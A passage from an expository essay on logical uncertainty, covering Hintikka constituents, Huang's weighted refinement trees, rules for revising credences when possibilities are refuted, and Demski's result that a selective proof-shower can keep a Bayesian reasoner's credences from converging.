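The supposition in step 3 is therefore false. The argument allows unlimited time and memory, so the obstacle is not the enormous number of refinements. The argument applies to any mechanical, complete test, so a cleverer test would not avoid the problem. It also applies when < is the only predicate, because validity is undecidable even for a language with a single two-place predicate.

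Each finite set of constituents still has a depth sufficient to expose its inconsistent members. Fix a finite vocabulary and a depth d. There are finitely many constituents of depth d, and each inconsistent one has some depth at which all its refinements fail. Let h(d) be the greatest of these depths. Expanding every constituent of depth d to depth h(d) exposes all the inconsistent ones, and those that still have a passing refinement are consistent. For any particular d, a program with h(d) written into it would correctly decide which of these constituents are consistent. But no single program can compute, for every d, a number at least as large as h(d).

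It follows that for any computable function b, h(d) is greater than b(d) at infinitely many depths d. If there were only finitely many such depths, we could write the correct values for them into a program and use b for the rest, which would give a computable bound on h after all.

No algorithm can calculate, for every depth, even the number or proportion of constituents that are inconsistent. If we knew that exactly n of the constituents of depth d were inconsistent, we could expand them all, one level at a time, until we had found n inconsistent ones. The others would have to be consistent, so an algorithm for counting the inconsistent constituents would also let us identify them, which no general method can do.

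These results concern general methods, and individual cases can still be easy, as C was. The results also do not imply that most inconsistencies are deeply hidden. Of the 2^256 − 1 refinements considered earlier, the test rejects all but 255 immediately, and 24 of those 255 are inconsistent and fail at the next level.

### A sentence that is inconsistent if a program halts

Turing's construction makes it possible to write sentences whose consistency depends on what a program does. Take any computer program, and let H be the conjunction of three statements:

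- There is a first moment, at which the program is at its first instruction and the memory is blank.
- Every moment is followed by another, at which the current instruction and the memory are as the program prescribes.
- At no moment does the program reach an instruction to stop.

The predicates of H describe the program's run, as in Turing's sentences. If the program halts after n steps, we can derive what happens at each step from the first two statements, until we derive that the program has reached a stop instruction, which contradicts the third statement. If the program never halts, its run is a model of H. H is therefore inconsistent exactly when the program halts.

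Suppose the program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so H is consistent exactly when the conjecture is true. Someone who does not know whether it is true could convert H into normal form and begin expanding. If the conjecture is false, all the constituents in the normal form are inconsistent, and the last of their refinements will fail the test at some finite depth. If it is true, at least one refinement will pass at every depth.

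If some refinements still pass at depth 100, that does not show that H is consistent. If there were a computable bound on the depth required, expanding that far would settle the conjecture, and the same procedure would decide whether any other program halts, which no procedure can do.

### Cases in which nothing stays hidden

Monadic logic does not have this problem. Its constituents beyond depth 1 can be inconsistent, as 252 of the 256 were in the earlier example, but the agreement condition alone rejects all of these without any expansion. A monadic description of y never mentions x, so deleting x from it changes nothing, and every individual's list of companions must match the constituent's own list of what exists. Exactly one refinement of each depth-1 constituent therefore passes at each greater depth, and it is consistent. Hintikka similarly remarks in a note to *Surface Information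 and Depth Information* that a single clause of his own test is enough to find all the inconsistencies in the monadic case.

Axioms can also remove the problem, even when the vocabulary includes a relation. In a language with equality, consider the axioms for an order like that of the rational numbers. Under these axioms, there is at least one individual, nothing is less than itself, < is transitive, and there is no greatest or least individual. Of any two different individuals, one is less than the other, and a third lies between them. In a comparison game between any two models of these axioms, the responder can always answer with an individual in the corresponding position relative to those already picked. All models therefore satisfy the same constituent at each depth, so exactly one constituent of each depth is consistent with the axioms. We can find it by expanding and eliminating until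 only one is left.

More generally, for any finite list of axioms, we can compute a depth that exposes every constituent of depth d that conflicts with them if and only if some algorithm decides what follows from the axioms. Given a way to compute this depth, we can decide whether a sentence follows by expanding to that depth. Given a decision algorithm, we can use it to find all the conflicting constituents of depth d, expand each one together with the axioms until every refinement fails, and take the greatest depth reached.

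## Assigning credences to possibilities at each depth

Exactly one constituent of each depth is true. A reasoner can reject the constituents that fail the mechanical test, but it has no general way of telling which of the others are consistent. It can still give each constituent a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and use these as credences. Hintikka described such a scheme in prose in *Surface Information and Depth Information*, with a rule for moving weight away from constituents that turn out to be inconsistent. In 2019, Huang defined the scheme mathematically. He separated the weights from the rule for changing them, and used the weights to assign credences to sentences, which he believed nobody had done before.

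### The refinement tree

Constituents of different depths can be true together. For example, if one of the 15 depth-2 refinements of All P is true, so is All P. The weights at one depth therefore constrain the weights at other depths. Huang calls the tree of constituents and their refinements a *refinement tree*.

Each constituent below the root must have a single parent, so that its weight is counted only once. A refinement shared by two parents of the same depth must be inconsistent, because a model of it would make both parents true, which is impossible. We can therefore cut one of the links without changing when either parent is true. If we kept both links, a shared refinement with weight 0.1 would contribute 0.1 to each parent, and the parents' level would add up to 1.1 when the level below added up to 1.

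The examples below find a constituent's parent by deleting its innermost layer of quantifiers, as before.

A *Hintikka tree* is a refinement tree with a weight H(δ) between 0 and 1 on every constituent δ, subject to two conditions:

1. The root has weight 1.
2. The weight of each constituent is the sum of its children's weights.

The weights at each depth add up to 1, because they do at depth 0 and going one level deeper only divides up the existing weight.

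The weights describe a random walk down the tree from the root. From each constituent, the walk moves to a given child with probability equal to the child's weight divided by the constituent's. H(δ) is then the probability that the walk passes through δ. Huang proves that the weights determine a unique probability distribution over the walk's infinite paths.

By Gaifman's theorem, coherent credences correspond to a probability distribution over models. A Hintikka tree has a distribution over paths instead, and some paths describe no model. Once a path reaches an inconsistent constituent, everything below it is inconsistent, but the path still continues forever. Huang points out that a constituent's weight does not have to reflect the fraction of models in which it is true. If it did, every inconsistent constituent would have weight 0, and the reasoner would be logically omniscient.

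### From weights to credences in sentences

The credence in a sentence φ is the total weight of the constituents in its normal form:

cr(φ) = the sum of H(δ) over all constituents δ in the normal form of φ.

In the language whose only predicate is P, suppose that the four constituents Mixed, All P, No P and Empty each have weight 1/4.

| Sentence | Normal form | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| ∀x Px | All P, Empty | 1/2 |
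| ∃x Px | Mixed, All P | 1/2 |
| ∀x Px ∧ ∃x Px | All P | 1/4 |
| ∀x Px → ∃x Px | Mixed, All P, No P | 3/4 |

So "everything is P" has credence 1/2. If we exclude the empty domain, three constituents remain, each with weight 1/3, and the credence of "everything is P" falls to 1/3.

Calculating at a greater depth gives the same credence. At depth 2, the normal form of ∀x Px contains the 15 refinements of All P and the one refinement of Empty, and by the second condition their weights add up to 1/4 + 1/4.

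### A tree with a hidden inconsistency

All four constituents in this example are consistent, so the credences express uncertainty only about what the world is like. The invented tree below also contains an inconsistent possibility that still passes the test.

| Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.6) | A1 (0.4) | consistent |
| | A2 (0.2) | inconsistent, but passes the test |
| B (0.4) | B1 (0.3) | consistent |
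| | B2 (0.1) | consistent |

All the refinements of A2 fail the test at depth 3, so A2 is a contradiction, but the reasoner has only expanded to depth 2 and still gives it credence 0.2. The valid sentence "A1 or B1 or B2" has credence only 0.8. Let X be a sentence with normal form "A1 or A2" and Y a sentence with normal form "A1". X and Y are logically equivalent because A2 is never true, but cr(X) = 0.6 and cr(Y) = 0.4.

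The same thing happens with the 255 depth-2 constituents for < that refine "there are things, and none is less than itself" and pass the test. Suppose the parent has weight 1/4 and divides it equally among them, so that each has weight 1/1020. Now add either of these claims to the parent:

- *Something has something above it:* ∃x ∃y (x < y ∧ ¬(y < x)).
- *Something has something below it:* ∃x ∃y (y < x ∧ ¬(x < y)).

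The two claims are equivalent, because if we swap the names of the variables in the second, it differs from the first only in the order of its quantifiers. Of the 255 constituents, 240 list a kind with something above it, 240 list a kind with something below it, and 228 list both. Each claim together with the parent therefore has credence 240/1020, or about 0.235, while the parent together with both claims has credence 228/1020, or about 0.224, even though all three combinations are equivalent. The credences differ because the normal form of each single claim with the parent includes 12 of the 24 hidden inconsistencies, while the normal form with both claims includes none.

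Hintikka describes a similar effect in a note to *Surface Information and Depth Information*. The disjunction of all the consistent constituents of a given depth is valid, so it carries no information about the world. But at that depth it seems informative, because it excludes possibilities that still look acceptable. With the weights above, the disjunction of the 231 consistent refinements has credence 231/1020, although it is equivalent to the parent, which has credence 255/1020.

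Huang uses any two different inconsistent constituents of the same depth to prove that omniscience can fail. Each is equivalent to their conjunction, because none of the three is ever true. But the conjunction's normal form contains no constituents, so its credence is 0, while each constituent can have positive weight.

A reasoner can now assign a credence of one half to the claim that a remote digit of pi is odd. Let T be the conjunction of the axioms that the calculation uses. One of the two sentences "T, and the digit is odd" and "T, and the digit is even" is inconsistent, but both can have positive credence until the reasoner exposes the inconsistency. If their credences are equal, the credence in "odd" conditional on T, cr(T and odd)/cr(T), is one half.

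### Which laws of probability survive

The table compares the standard laws, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to The Problem of Induction*, with credences from a Hintikka tree.

| Standard law | In a Hintikka tree |
|---|---|
| P(X) is between 0 and 1 | Always holds |
| P(not-X) = 1 − P(X) | Always holds |
| P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y) | Always holds |
| If X and Y are logically incompatible, P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) | Can fail if their normal forms share a hidden inconsistency |
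| If X is valid, P(X) = 1 | Can fail if its normal form omits a hidden inconsistency |
| If X is inconsistent, P(X) = 0 | Can fail if its normal form contains a hidden inconsistency |

The laws that always hold depend only on how sets of constituents combine. The normal form of not-X contains exactly the constituents of that depth that the normal form of X omits, so the credences of X and not-X add up to 1. The normal form of "X and Y" contains the constituents that the normal forms of X and Y share, so a conjunction never has a higher credence than either conjunct. Similarly, a disjunction never has a lower credence than either disjunct.

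Only the laws that depend on which sentences are consistent can fail. In the invented tree, let X be "A1 or A2" as before and let Z be "A2 or B1". X and Z are incompatible, because both could be true only if A2 were true, which is impossible. Their credences are 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 1.1, but the credence in "X or Z" is 0.9 because the 0.2 on A2 counts only once.

Huang uses the same rules to derive bounds on credences in quantified sentences. The credence in "there is an x such that φ" is at least the weight of any single constituent in its normal form. He contrasts this with Gaifman's condition, which determines the probability of such a claim from its instances for particular individuals. Huang's bounds come from kinds of individual, so they don't depend on having names for individuals.

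The failure of omniscience is therefore limited. Two sentences with the same normal form at the working depth must have the same credence, however different they look. For example, ∀x Px and ¬∃x ¬Px always have the same credence, as do a sentence and its double negation, and two sentences that differ only in the names of their bound variables. Every truth-table tautology also has credence 1, even if it is too long for anyone to check in practice. The reasoner in this model converts sentences into normal form perfectly and can be ignorant only of inconsistencies in the constituents themselves.

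### Keeping unrefuted possibilities open

The definition of a Hintikka tree allows many sets of weights, including some that would make the reasoner certain of falsehoods. In the invented tree, if A1 had weight 0, the reasoner would be certain that A1 is false, although it is consistent. Rescaling could never correct this mistake, because 0 multiplied by any factor is still 0.

Huang therefore calls a Hintikka tree *reasonable* if every constituent that passes the test has positive weight. In a reasonable tree, only valid sentences have credence 1. If cr(φ) = 1, every constituent outside the normal form of φ has weight 0, so it fails the test and is inconsistent. The normal form of φ therefore contains every consistent constituent of its depth, which makes φ valid. The same argument applied to the negation shows that only inconsistent sentences have credence 0. A reasoner that accepts a sentence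 as proved only when its credence reaches 1 will never accept an invalid one, though it may miss many valid ones.

A reasoner can also impose the converse, that every constituent that fails the test has weight 0, at the depths it has reached. Imposing it on the whole tree would make the reasoner omniscient. At some depth, all the refinements of an inconsistent constituent fail the test. If they all had weight 0, the second condition would give the constituent itself weight 0, however early it appears. A reasoner that is uncertain about logic must therefore put some weight on constituents beyond its working depth that it will reject when it reaches them. In the invented tree, the 0.2 on A2 has to go to refinements that all fail at depth 3, and the reasoner will then need a rule for moving that weight elsewhere.

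### Equal weights and the alternatives

The simplest way to satisfy the requirement is to give all constituents of the same depth equal weight. Huang's example is an "uninformative" tree, in which each constituent's weight is 1 divided by the number of constituents of its depth. He uses the same weights by default in *Elementary Logic in Linear Space*.

These equal weights conflict with the second condition if we find parents by deleting the innermost layer of quantifiers. Empty then has only one refinement at each depth, so its weight can't change, but equal weights would give it 1/4 at depth 1 and 1/256 at depth 2. Since an inconsistent constituent can go under any parent without affecting what the parent is equivalent to, we could rearrange the tree so that each of the four depth-1 constituents has 64 children. That would satisfy both conditions, but the tree would no longer match the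 procedure for converting sentences. ∃x ¬Px would have credence 1/2 at depth 1, while its conjunction with a depth-2 tautology would have credence 240/256, or 15/16, so a conjunction would have a higher credence than one of its conjuncts. This doesn't affect Huang's result about omniscience, which only requires positive weight on an inconsistent constituent.

With the original parents, "equal weights" can mean at least two things:

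- *Equal division from the top.* Each constituent divides its weight equally among its children. All P has weight 1/4, and each of its 15 refinements has 1/60. Each of Mixed's 225 refinements has 1/900.
- *Equal weights at a chosen depth.* The reasoner gives every constituent of depth 2 the weight 1/256 and adds upwards. All P then has weight 15/256, Mixed has 225/256, and Empty has 1/256.

"Everything is P" has credence 1/2 on the first method and 16/256, or 1/16, on the second.

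A reasoner that knows some models can use them to choose unequal weights. In the 2020 paper, Huang gives each constituent a score and divides a parent's weight among its children in proportion to their scores. A constituent that the reasoner has refuted scores 0. Any other constituent scores 1 − f/(m + a), where m is the number of models the reasoner knows, f is the number of these in which it has found the constituent to be false, and a is a positive constant that keeps the score above 0. Suppose a is 1, the reasoner knows four models and can check all of them, and a parent has three unrefuted children that are true in three, one and none of the models respectively. Their scores are 4/5, 2/5 and 1/5, so they divide the parent's weight in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. A reasoner that knows no models and has refuted nothing gives every child a score of 1, which amounts to equal division from the top.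 If every child scores 0, the rule is undefined because the scores sum to 0, and the reasoner has to revise the parent's weight.

Weights can also come from inductive logic, the study of how strongly observed instances support a generalisation. Huang notes that any inductive method that applies to constituents can supply weights for a Hintikka tree. Hintikka developed one in the 1960s for monadic languages, with a parameter α that controls how sceptical the reasoner is about generalisations. In a simple version, a constituent that lists w of the K possible kinds has a weight proportional to (w/K)^α. For a whole number α, (w/K)^α is the chance that α individuals would all belong to the listed kinds if each were equally likely to be of any kind. With one predicate and a non-empty domain, α = 0 gives Mixed, All P and No P equal weights of 1/3. With α = 2, Mixed has 2/3 and the other two have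 1/6 each, and with α = 10, All P has only 1/1026.

This makes explicit how orderly the reasoner expects the world to be, an assumption that equal weights leave implicit. But Hintikka designed these weights for monadic constituents of depth 1, which are all consistent. In a language with relations, we cannot tell from the number of kinds a constituent lists whether those kinds can exist together, so the formula does not help with hidden inconsistencies.

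### What could justify equal weights

The usual defence of equal weights is the principle of indifference, according to which possibilities deserve equal credence if the evidence favours none of them. The reasoner cannot tell which of the constituents that pass the test are inconsistent, so it may seem to have no reason to favour one over another.

The principle's answer depends on how the possibilities are divided, and here inconsistent possibilities affect the division. Mixed has 15 times as many depth-2 refinements as All P, but each of the two has only one consistent refinement. If the reasoner gives equal weight to all 256 depth-2 constituents, Mixed gets more weight than All P only because it has more inconsistent refinements.

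Removing the constituents that fail the test solves the problem in the monadic case, where the four that remain at depth 2 have weight 1/4 each and "everything is P" has credence 1/2 again. It does not solve the problem for the relation <. About 2^240 depth-2 constituents pass the test, and only 256 of them are compatible with "nothing is less than itself" (the 255 refinements considered above and the one for the empty domain). Weighting the passing constituents equally would give this sentence a credence of about 2^−232, compared with 1/2 at depth 1. Even a reasoner that could identify every inconsistency would face the same problem, because some depth-1 constituents have far more consistent refinements than others.

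Symmetry supports equal weights for only some of the possibilities. Exchanging P with not-P turns All P into No P, so a reasoner with no information about P has a reason to give them equal weight. No such exchange turns All P into Mixed. For <, reversing the relation turns the 12 inconsistent constituents with something above but nothing below into the other 12. This is a reason to give each constituent the same weight as its mirror image, but not to give all 255 the same weight.

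Hintikka acknowledged in *Surface Information and Depth Information* that his results assumed an even distribution or some similar principle, but he expected most natural principles to give similar results. This is plausible for general conclusions, such as that a valid sentence can have a credence below 1, since this happens in any reasonable tree with weight on a hidden inconsistency. But the numbers depend on the principle, as the credences of 1/2 and 1/16 for "everything is P" show.

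The best argument for equal division from the top is practical. A reasoner can calculate it without knowing which constituents are consistent, and it leaves every unrefuted possibility open. These advantages make it a usable starting point, but they aren't evidence that the resulting credences are accurate. Further expansion can correct the weights of inconsistent constituents by refuting them. But All P and Mixed are both consistent, so no refutation can show how much weight either should have had.

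## Revising credences when a possibility is refuted

When a reasoner expands the invented tree to depth 3 and refutes A2, it must move A2's weight of 0.2 either to A1 alone, which has the same parent, or to all the remaining possibilities. The two choices give different credences, and only the first guarantees that the credences converge as the reasoner goes deeper.

### Local redistribution

Hintikka chose the first option, in a single paragraph of *Surface Information and Depth Information*, and Huang turned that paragraph into a definition. Say that a constituent *survives* if at least one of its refinements at the depth the reasoner has reached passes the test. (A constituent at exactly that depth survives if it passes the test itself.) When the reasoner refutes a constituent R, it does the following:

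1. Go up the tree from R to the nearest ancestor that still has a surviving child. Call this ancestor N.
2. Set the weight of R to 0, along with the weights of everything below R and of any constituents between R and N.
3. Multiply the weight of every surviving constituent below N by the same factor, which is N's weight divided by the total weight of N's surviving children.
4. Leave all other weights as they are, including N's.

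When A2 is refuted, N is A. Its only surviving child is A1, whose weight is multiplied by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and rises from 0.4 to 0.6. B1 and B2 keep their weights of 0.3 and 0.1. The equivalent sentences X ("A1 or A2") and Y ("A1") now both have credence 0.6, and the valid sentence "A1 or B1 or B2" has credence 1. If A1 had also been refuted, N would have been the root, and B1 and B2 would have risen to 0.75 and 0.25.

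The 255 constituents for <, which shared a weight of 1/4, are revised in the same way. Once the 24 inconsistent ones fail at depth 3, the other 231 have weight 1/924 each. The claims "something has something above it" and "something has something below it" are equivalent to each other and to their conjunction, so all three should have the same credence. Conjoined with the parent, each now has credence 228/924, or about 0.247.

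Huang proves that the new weights still form a Hintikka tree, that N's weight does not change, and that the order of refutations makes no difference. The last property is easier to see from a formula for the result. Let H be the original weights, and let S(N) be the total original weight of N's surviving children. If the path from the root to a surviving constituent δ is δ₀, δ₁, …, δₖ = δ, the new weight of δ is

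H(δ₁)/S(δ₀) × H(δ₂)/S(δ₁) × … × H(δₖ)/S(δₖ₋₁).

The revision depends only on which constituents survive. If the random walk down the tree enters a dead end, it goes back to the last fork with any surviving branches and randomly takes one of them.

### Why the credences converge

Under this rule, a possibility that is never refuted never loses weight. When a possibility δ survives a refutation, its weight is multiplied by a factor of at least 1 if δ lies below N, and stays the same if δ is N or lies outside N's part of the tree. There are no other cases, because any surviving ancestor of R is either N or above N.

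The weight of a consistent constituent therefore never falls as the reasoner expands to greater depths, and cannot exceed 1, so it converges. The weight of an inconsistent constituent also converges, because by completeness all its refinements eventually fail, and from then on its weight stays at 0. The credence in a sentence is a sum of finitely many weights, so it also converges.

The formula implies a stronger result than Huang's statement. Each constituent has finitely many children, so each S(N) can shrink only finitely many times. The weights at depth d reach their final values once the reasoner has expanded to depth h(d), which exposes every inconsistent constituent of depth d. But the reasoner cannot tell in general when it has reached h(d), and no algorithm can compute the limit.

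If the original tree was reasonable, then in the limit a constituent has weight 0 if and only if it is inconsistent. Huang's proof relies on the claim that the tree stays reasonable after every revision, but that claim is not quite right as stated. For example, the earlier constituent C passes the test at depth 2, so a reasonable tree must give it positive weight. Once all its refinements fail at depth 3, however, its revised weight is 0. The proof requires only that every surviving constituent have positive weight, and the revision rule preserves that.

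### Global conditioning

The other option is global conditioning, in which the reasoner sets the weight of the refuted possibilities to 0 and divides the weight of each survivor by the total that is left. After A2 is refuted, the total left is 0.8, so A1 goes to 0.5, B1 to 0.375 and B2 to 0.125. B's total rises from 0.4 to 0.5 because one of A's refinements failed.

The difference grows with the number of failures. Suppose A and B each have weight 1/2 and four refinements of weight 1/8. Suppose also that three of A's refinements fail and all of B's survive.

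| | A | A's surviving refinement | B | Each of B's refinements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Local redistribution | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Global conditioning | 1/5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1/5 |

Huang describes the local rule as a form of Bayesian update, in which the reasoner refutes some possibilities and rescales the rest. This is true of all the credences only when N is the root, as in one of Huang's examples, where a depth-1 possibility with weight 1/3 fails and the two others take over its weight. In the table, N is A, so the local rule applies Bayes' theorem only to credences conditional on A and leaves the credence in A unchanged. If the reasoner learns only that none of the three refinements is true, Bayes' theorem gives the global answer. The probability of this is 1/4 if A is true and 1 if B is true, so the odds of A to B change from 1 : 1 to 1 : 4.

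### Are failed refinements evidence against their parent?

But the reasoner has learned that the three refinements are inconsistent, not just that they are false. What this implies about A depends on how likely this result was if A is true and how likely it was if B is true. The weights of a Hintikka tree do not include these probabilities.

Suppose the reasoner knew in advance that exactly one of A's four refinements was consistent, and thought each equally likely to be that one, whether or not A is true. The refinements would still have weight 1/8 each. Learning that a particular three are inconsistent had probability 1/4 whether A or B is true, so Bayes' theorem leaves A at 1/2. In this case the local rule is Bayesian, and global conditioning is a mistake.

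Now suppose that A itself has a 1/4 chance of being inconsistent. If A is consistent, exactly one of its refinements is too, and A is true with probability 2/3. The credence in A is again 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. The reasoner then tests three refinements, and all fail. This result is certain if A is inconsistent and has probability 1/4 if A is consistent, so the chance that A is consistent falls from 3/4 to 3/7. The credence in A falls to 2/7, which is between the local answer of 1/2 and the global answer of 1/5. If the fourth refinement then turned out to be consistent, the credence in A would rise to 2/3, which neither rule would give.

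While it is uncertain whether a parent constituent is consistent, the failure of some of its refinements can be evidence against it. The local rule ignores this evidence. An inconsistent constituent keeps its weight, and may gain some from its relatives, until its last refinement fails and its weight drops to 0. A mathematician who had seen 999 of 1,000 ways to realise a hypothesis end in contradiction would probably doubt the hypothesis before the last one failed.

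The number of failures can also mean nothing at all. In the language whose only predicate is P, each depth-1 constituent has one consistent refinement at depth 2, but Mixed also has 224 inconsistent ones, All P and No P have 14 each, and Empty has none. These are the credences after the reasoner has refuted all 252, for the two kinds of equal weighting described earlier:

| Original weights | Rule | All P | No P | Mixed | Empty |
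|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division from the top | local | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Equal division from the top | global | 15/256 | 15/256 | 1/256 | 225/256 |
| Equal weights at depth 2 | local | 15/256 | 15/256 | 225/256 | 1/256 |
| Equal weights at depth 2 | global | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

With equal division from the top, global conditioning makes the reasoner 88% confident that nothing exists, only because the empty world has no details that could prove inconsistent. With equal weights at depth 2, the local rule goes wrong, because Mixed keeps the weight it got from its 224 inconsistent refinements. The local rule suits a reasoner that weighted the parents first and then divided those weights among the refinements, while global conditioning suits one that weighted the refinements first and then added up their weights.

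### When global conditioning converges

Unlike the local rule, global conditioning is not guaranteed to converge, but it does converge whenever the infinite paths that are never refuted have positive total weight. Let the surviving weight of a constituent at some stage be the total original weight of its refinements that have passed the test so far. The credence in the constituent is then its surviving weight divided by the surviving weight of the whole tree. Neither weight can increase, so both have limits. The limit for the whole tree is the total weight of the paths that are never refuted, and if it is positive, the ratio converges.

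Credences that converge in this way can still have an unreasonable limit. Consider the language with P again, with weight divided equally from the top. Empty has one refinement at every depth, so its surviving weight stays at 1/4. The surviving refinement of All P at depth 2 has 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 refinements at depth 3, and only one of them passes. The surviving weight of All P therefore shrinks towards 0, and that of Mixed shrinks even faster. The credence in Empty is above 0.99999 by depth 3 and converges to 1, while the credences in All P, No P and Mixed converge to 0 even though all three are consistent.

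If the never-refuted paths have total weight 0, the ratio may not converge. It does not converge in a toy tree where A and B start with weight 1/2 each and refutations affect only one of them at each level. The first refutations cut A's surviving weight to a quarter of its current value. The next cut B's to a sixteenth of its current value, the next do the same to A's, and they continue to alternate in this way.

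| Level | A's surviving weight | B's surviving weight | Credence in A (global) | Credence in A (local) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/128 | 1/32 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/128 | 1/512 | 4/5 | 1/2 |

The global credence in A swings between 1/5 and 4/5 forever, although A and B each have a path that is never refuted. The tree shows only that the two conditions on a Hintikka tree allow this. Nobody has claimed that actual constituents behave this way.

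### Coin tosses and short contradictions

Global conditioning also works without constituents, by assigning truth values directly to sentences. *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least* gives a small example with three sentences A, B and C, exactly one of which is true. The reasoner does not know this at first, so it gives equal weight to the eight combinations of truth values, and A is true in four of them. It then proves four facts one at a time:

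| Newly proved | Combinations left | Credence in A |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 8 | 4/8 |
| At least one of A, B and C is true | 7 | 4/7 |
| A and B are not both true | 5 | 2/5 |
| A and C are not both true | 4 | 1/4 |
| B and C are not both true | 3 | 1/3 |

The last fact does not mention A but still changes the credence in A. That credence rises, falls and rises again, even though each step removes only impossible combinations.

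Kosoy (2014), in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, extends this to all the sentences of a formal system, and credits the idea to Benja Fallenstein. Imagine tossing a fair coin for each sentence to decide whether to call it true. If the result contains a contradiction whose proof has at most D symbols, toss all the coins again, and repeat until no such contradiction is left. The credence P_D(s) is the chance that s comes out true:

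P_D(s) = P₀(s | there is no contradiction of length at most D),

where P₀ is the distribution for the coins alone. Only finitely many sentences are short enough to appear in such a contradiction, so one could in principle calculate P_D(s) by listing cases. Every sentence longer than D has credence 1/2. D does the same job as depth in a Hintikka tree, but it limits the length of proofs rather than the nesting of quantifiers.

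For large enough D, P_D(s) is 1 if s is provable and 0 if its negation is provable. Kosoy left open whether P_D(s) converges when neither is provable. The sufficient condition above does not settle this, because the never-refuted assignments have total weight 0. Infinitely many coins decide contradictions such as "Y and not Y", so with probability 1 at least one of these contradictions is assigned true.

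Readers of the post disagreed about whether P_D(s) converges. One expected that it would not. Suppose X is a sentence that can be neither proved nor refuted, and Y is a long sentence that has not yet appeared in any contradiction. Y, "Y → X" and ¬X cannot all be true. Among the assignments that make X false, a quarter make both Y and "Y → X" true, so excluding this combination removes a quarter of the weight of ¬X and none of the weight of X. If the credence in X was 1/2, it rises to 4/7. There are infinitely many such sentences Y, so there is always another update of the same strength to come, and the credence can never settle strictly between 0 and 1.

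The reply was that each combination of Y, "Y → X" and ¬X has a mirror image, Y, "Y → ¬X" and X, which is also inconsistent. The two contradictions have nearly the same length, so raising D excludes both combinations at almost the same point, and their effects on the credence of X cancel. If X is a new symbol that no axiom mentions, swapping X and ¬X shows that its credence should stay near 1/2. The argument against convergence assumed that contradictions come one at a time in an unfavourable order, but P_D does not work that way. However, the symmetry covers only special sentences, and nobody in the discussion proved convergence for the rest.

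Another reader suggested a change that would force convergence. The revised procedure lists the sentences in order of length, leaving out negations, and tosses a coin to assign each a truth value. When the search finds a contradiction, the procedure reverses the value of only the latest sentence involved and keeps all earlier values. This is local redistribution in a tree whose branches are truth values, and it converges for the same reason: each choice can change only finitely often once the earlier ones have settled. As written, however, if both values of a sentence contradict earlier choices, the procedure could get stuck switching between them while the proof that the earlier choices contradict one another is still too long to find. Going back to an earlier sentence, as the local rule does, would avoid this.

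### Moving a credence with selected proofs

Whether P_D converges depends partly on the order in which contradictions appear. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (Demski, 2016) shows that someone who picks the order can keep an ordinary Bayesian reasoner's credences from converging. This person, the "troll" of the title, never says anything false and only chooses which theorems to prove to the reasoner.

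Demski credits the simplest version of the argument mainly to Scott Garrabrant. It applies to any computable credences in the sentences of arithmetic that obey the laws of probability for the connectives and give every theorem a credence above 0. Let x be a sentence with credence strictly between 0 and 1.

1. Some theorem t has credence at most 1/2 conditional on x. Otherwise, one could compute whether the credence in a sentence conditional on x is above 1/2, and the answer would be yes for every theorem and no for every sentence whose negation is a theorem. No algorithm can separate these two classes, even if it may give any answer it likes for the remaining sentences.
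2. The troll proves "x → t" to the reasoner. This is a theorem because t is one.
3. The reasoner conditions on "x → t", which excludes the cases where x is true and t is false. These make up at least half of the credence in x and none of the credence in ¬x, so the odds on x fall by at least half.
4. The new credences meet the same conditions as the old ones, so the troll can do it again.

Starting from 1/2, the credence in x falls to at most 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9. The troll can push it back up by doing the same to ¬x. If x can be neither proved nor refuted, the troll can move the credence down and up forever, as close to 0 and to 1 as it likes. If x is provable, the troll can make the reasoner nearly certain that x is false at any time before the proof appears.

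Each step relies on a consequence of x that the reasoner had not noticed. Demski compares this to learning of the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that uses the axiom of choice to show that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the same size as the original. Someone who finds this conclusion implausible may reasonably become less confident in the axiom. But every sentence has infinitely many such consequences, and so does its negation.

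A reasoner might defend itself by considering who chooses the proofs. Someone who draws balls from a pit at random gives better evidence about the colours in it than someone who picks out only the red ones. But in *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, a follow-up from May 2016, Demski sketched an argument that the manipulation is fairly easy. The troll can use theorems weaker than those that halve the odds, which blocks some ways of predicting it. Demski worried less about hostile outsiders than about a reasoner misleading itself through the order in which it happens to look for proofs.

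The same manipulation works against global conditioning on a Hintikka tree if the weights are computable and every surviving constituent has positive weight. Let T be a finite set of axioms strong enough for step 1, such as Robinson arithmetic, a weak fragment of Peano arithmetic. The troll looks for theorems t of T that have low credence given T and x, and shows the reasoner that the constituents in the normal form of "T, x and not t" are inconsistent. Each time, the odds on x given T fall by at least half.

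Local redistribution prevents endless swings of this kind. If t is deeper than x, refuting those constituents usually just moves weight among the refinements of "T and x". The credence in a sentence of depth d can change only when some constituent of depth d or less loses its last surviving refinement. This happens only finitely many times, whatever the troll does. The credence also ends at the same value whatever the order of refutations, provided all the inconsistencies are eventually exposed. A troll can still delay the refutation of an inconsistent constituent.

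This is consistent with Demski's theorem, because the theorem is about Bayesian updates and the local rule is not generally one. Demski wanted a Bayesian update because a reasoner planning ahead should endorse the way it will respond to a proof. Otherwise, it has a reason to change its rule in advance. He therefore saw a conflict between this kind of stability and resistance to trolls. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, written a month after the first follow-up, he came to doubt the assumptions he had used to make the planning argument precise.

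### Eisenstat's prior

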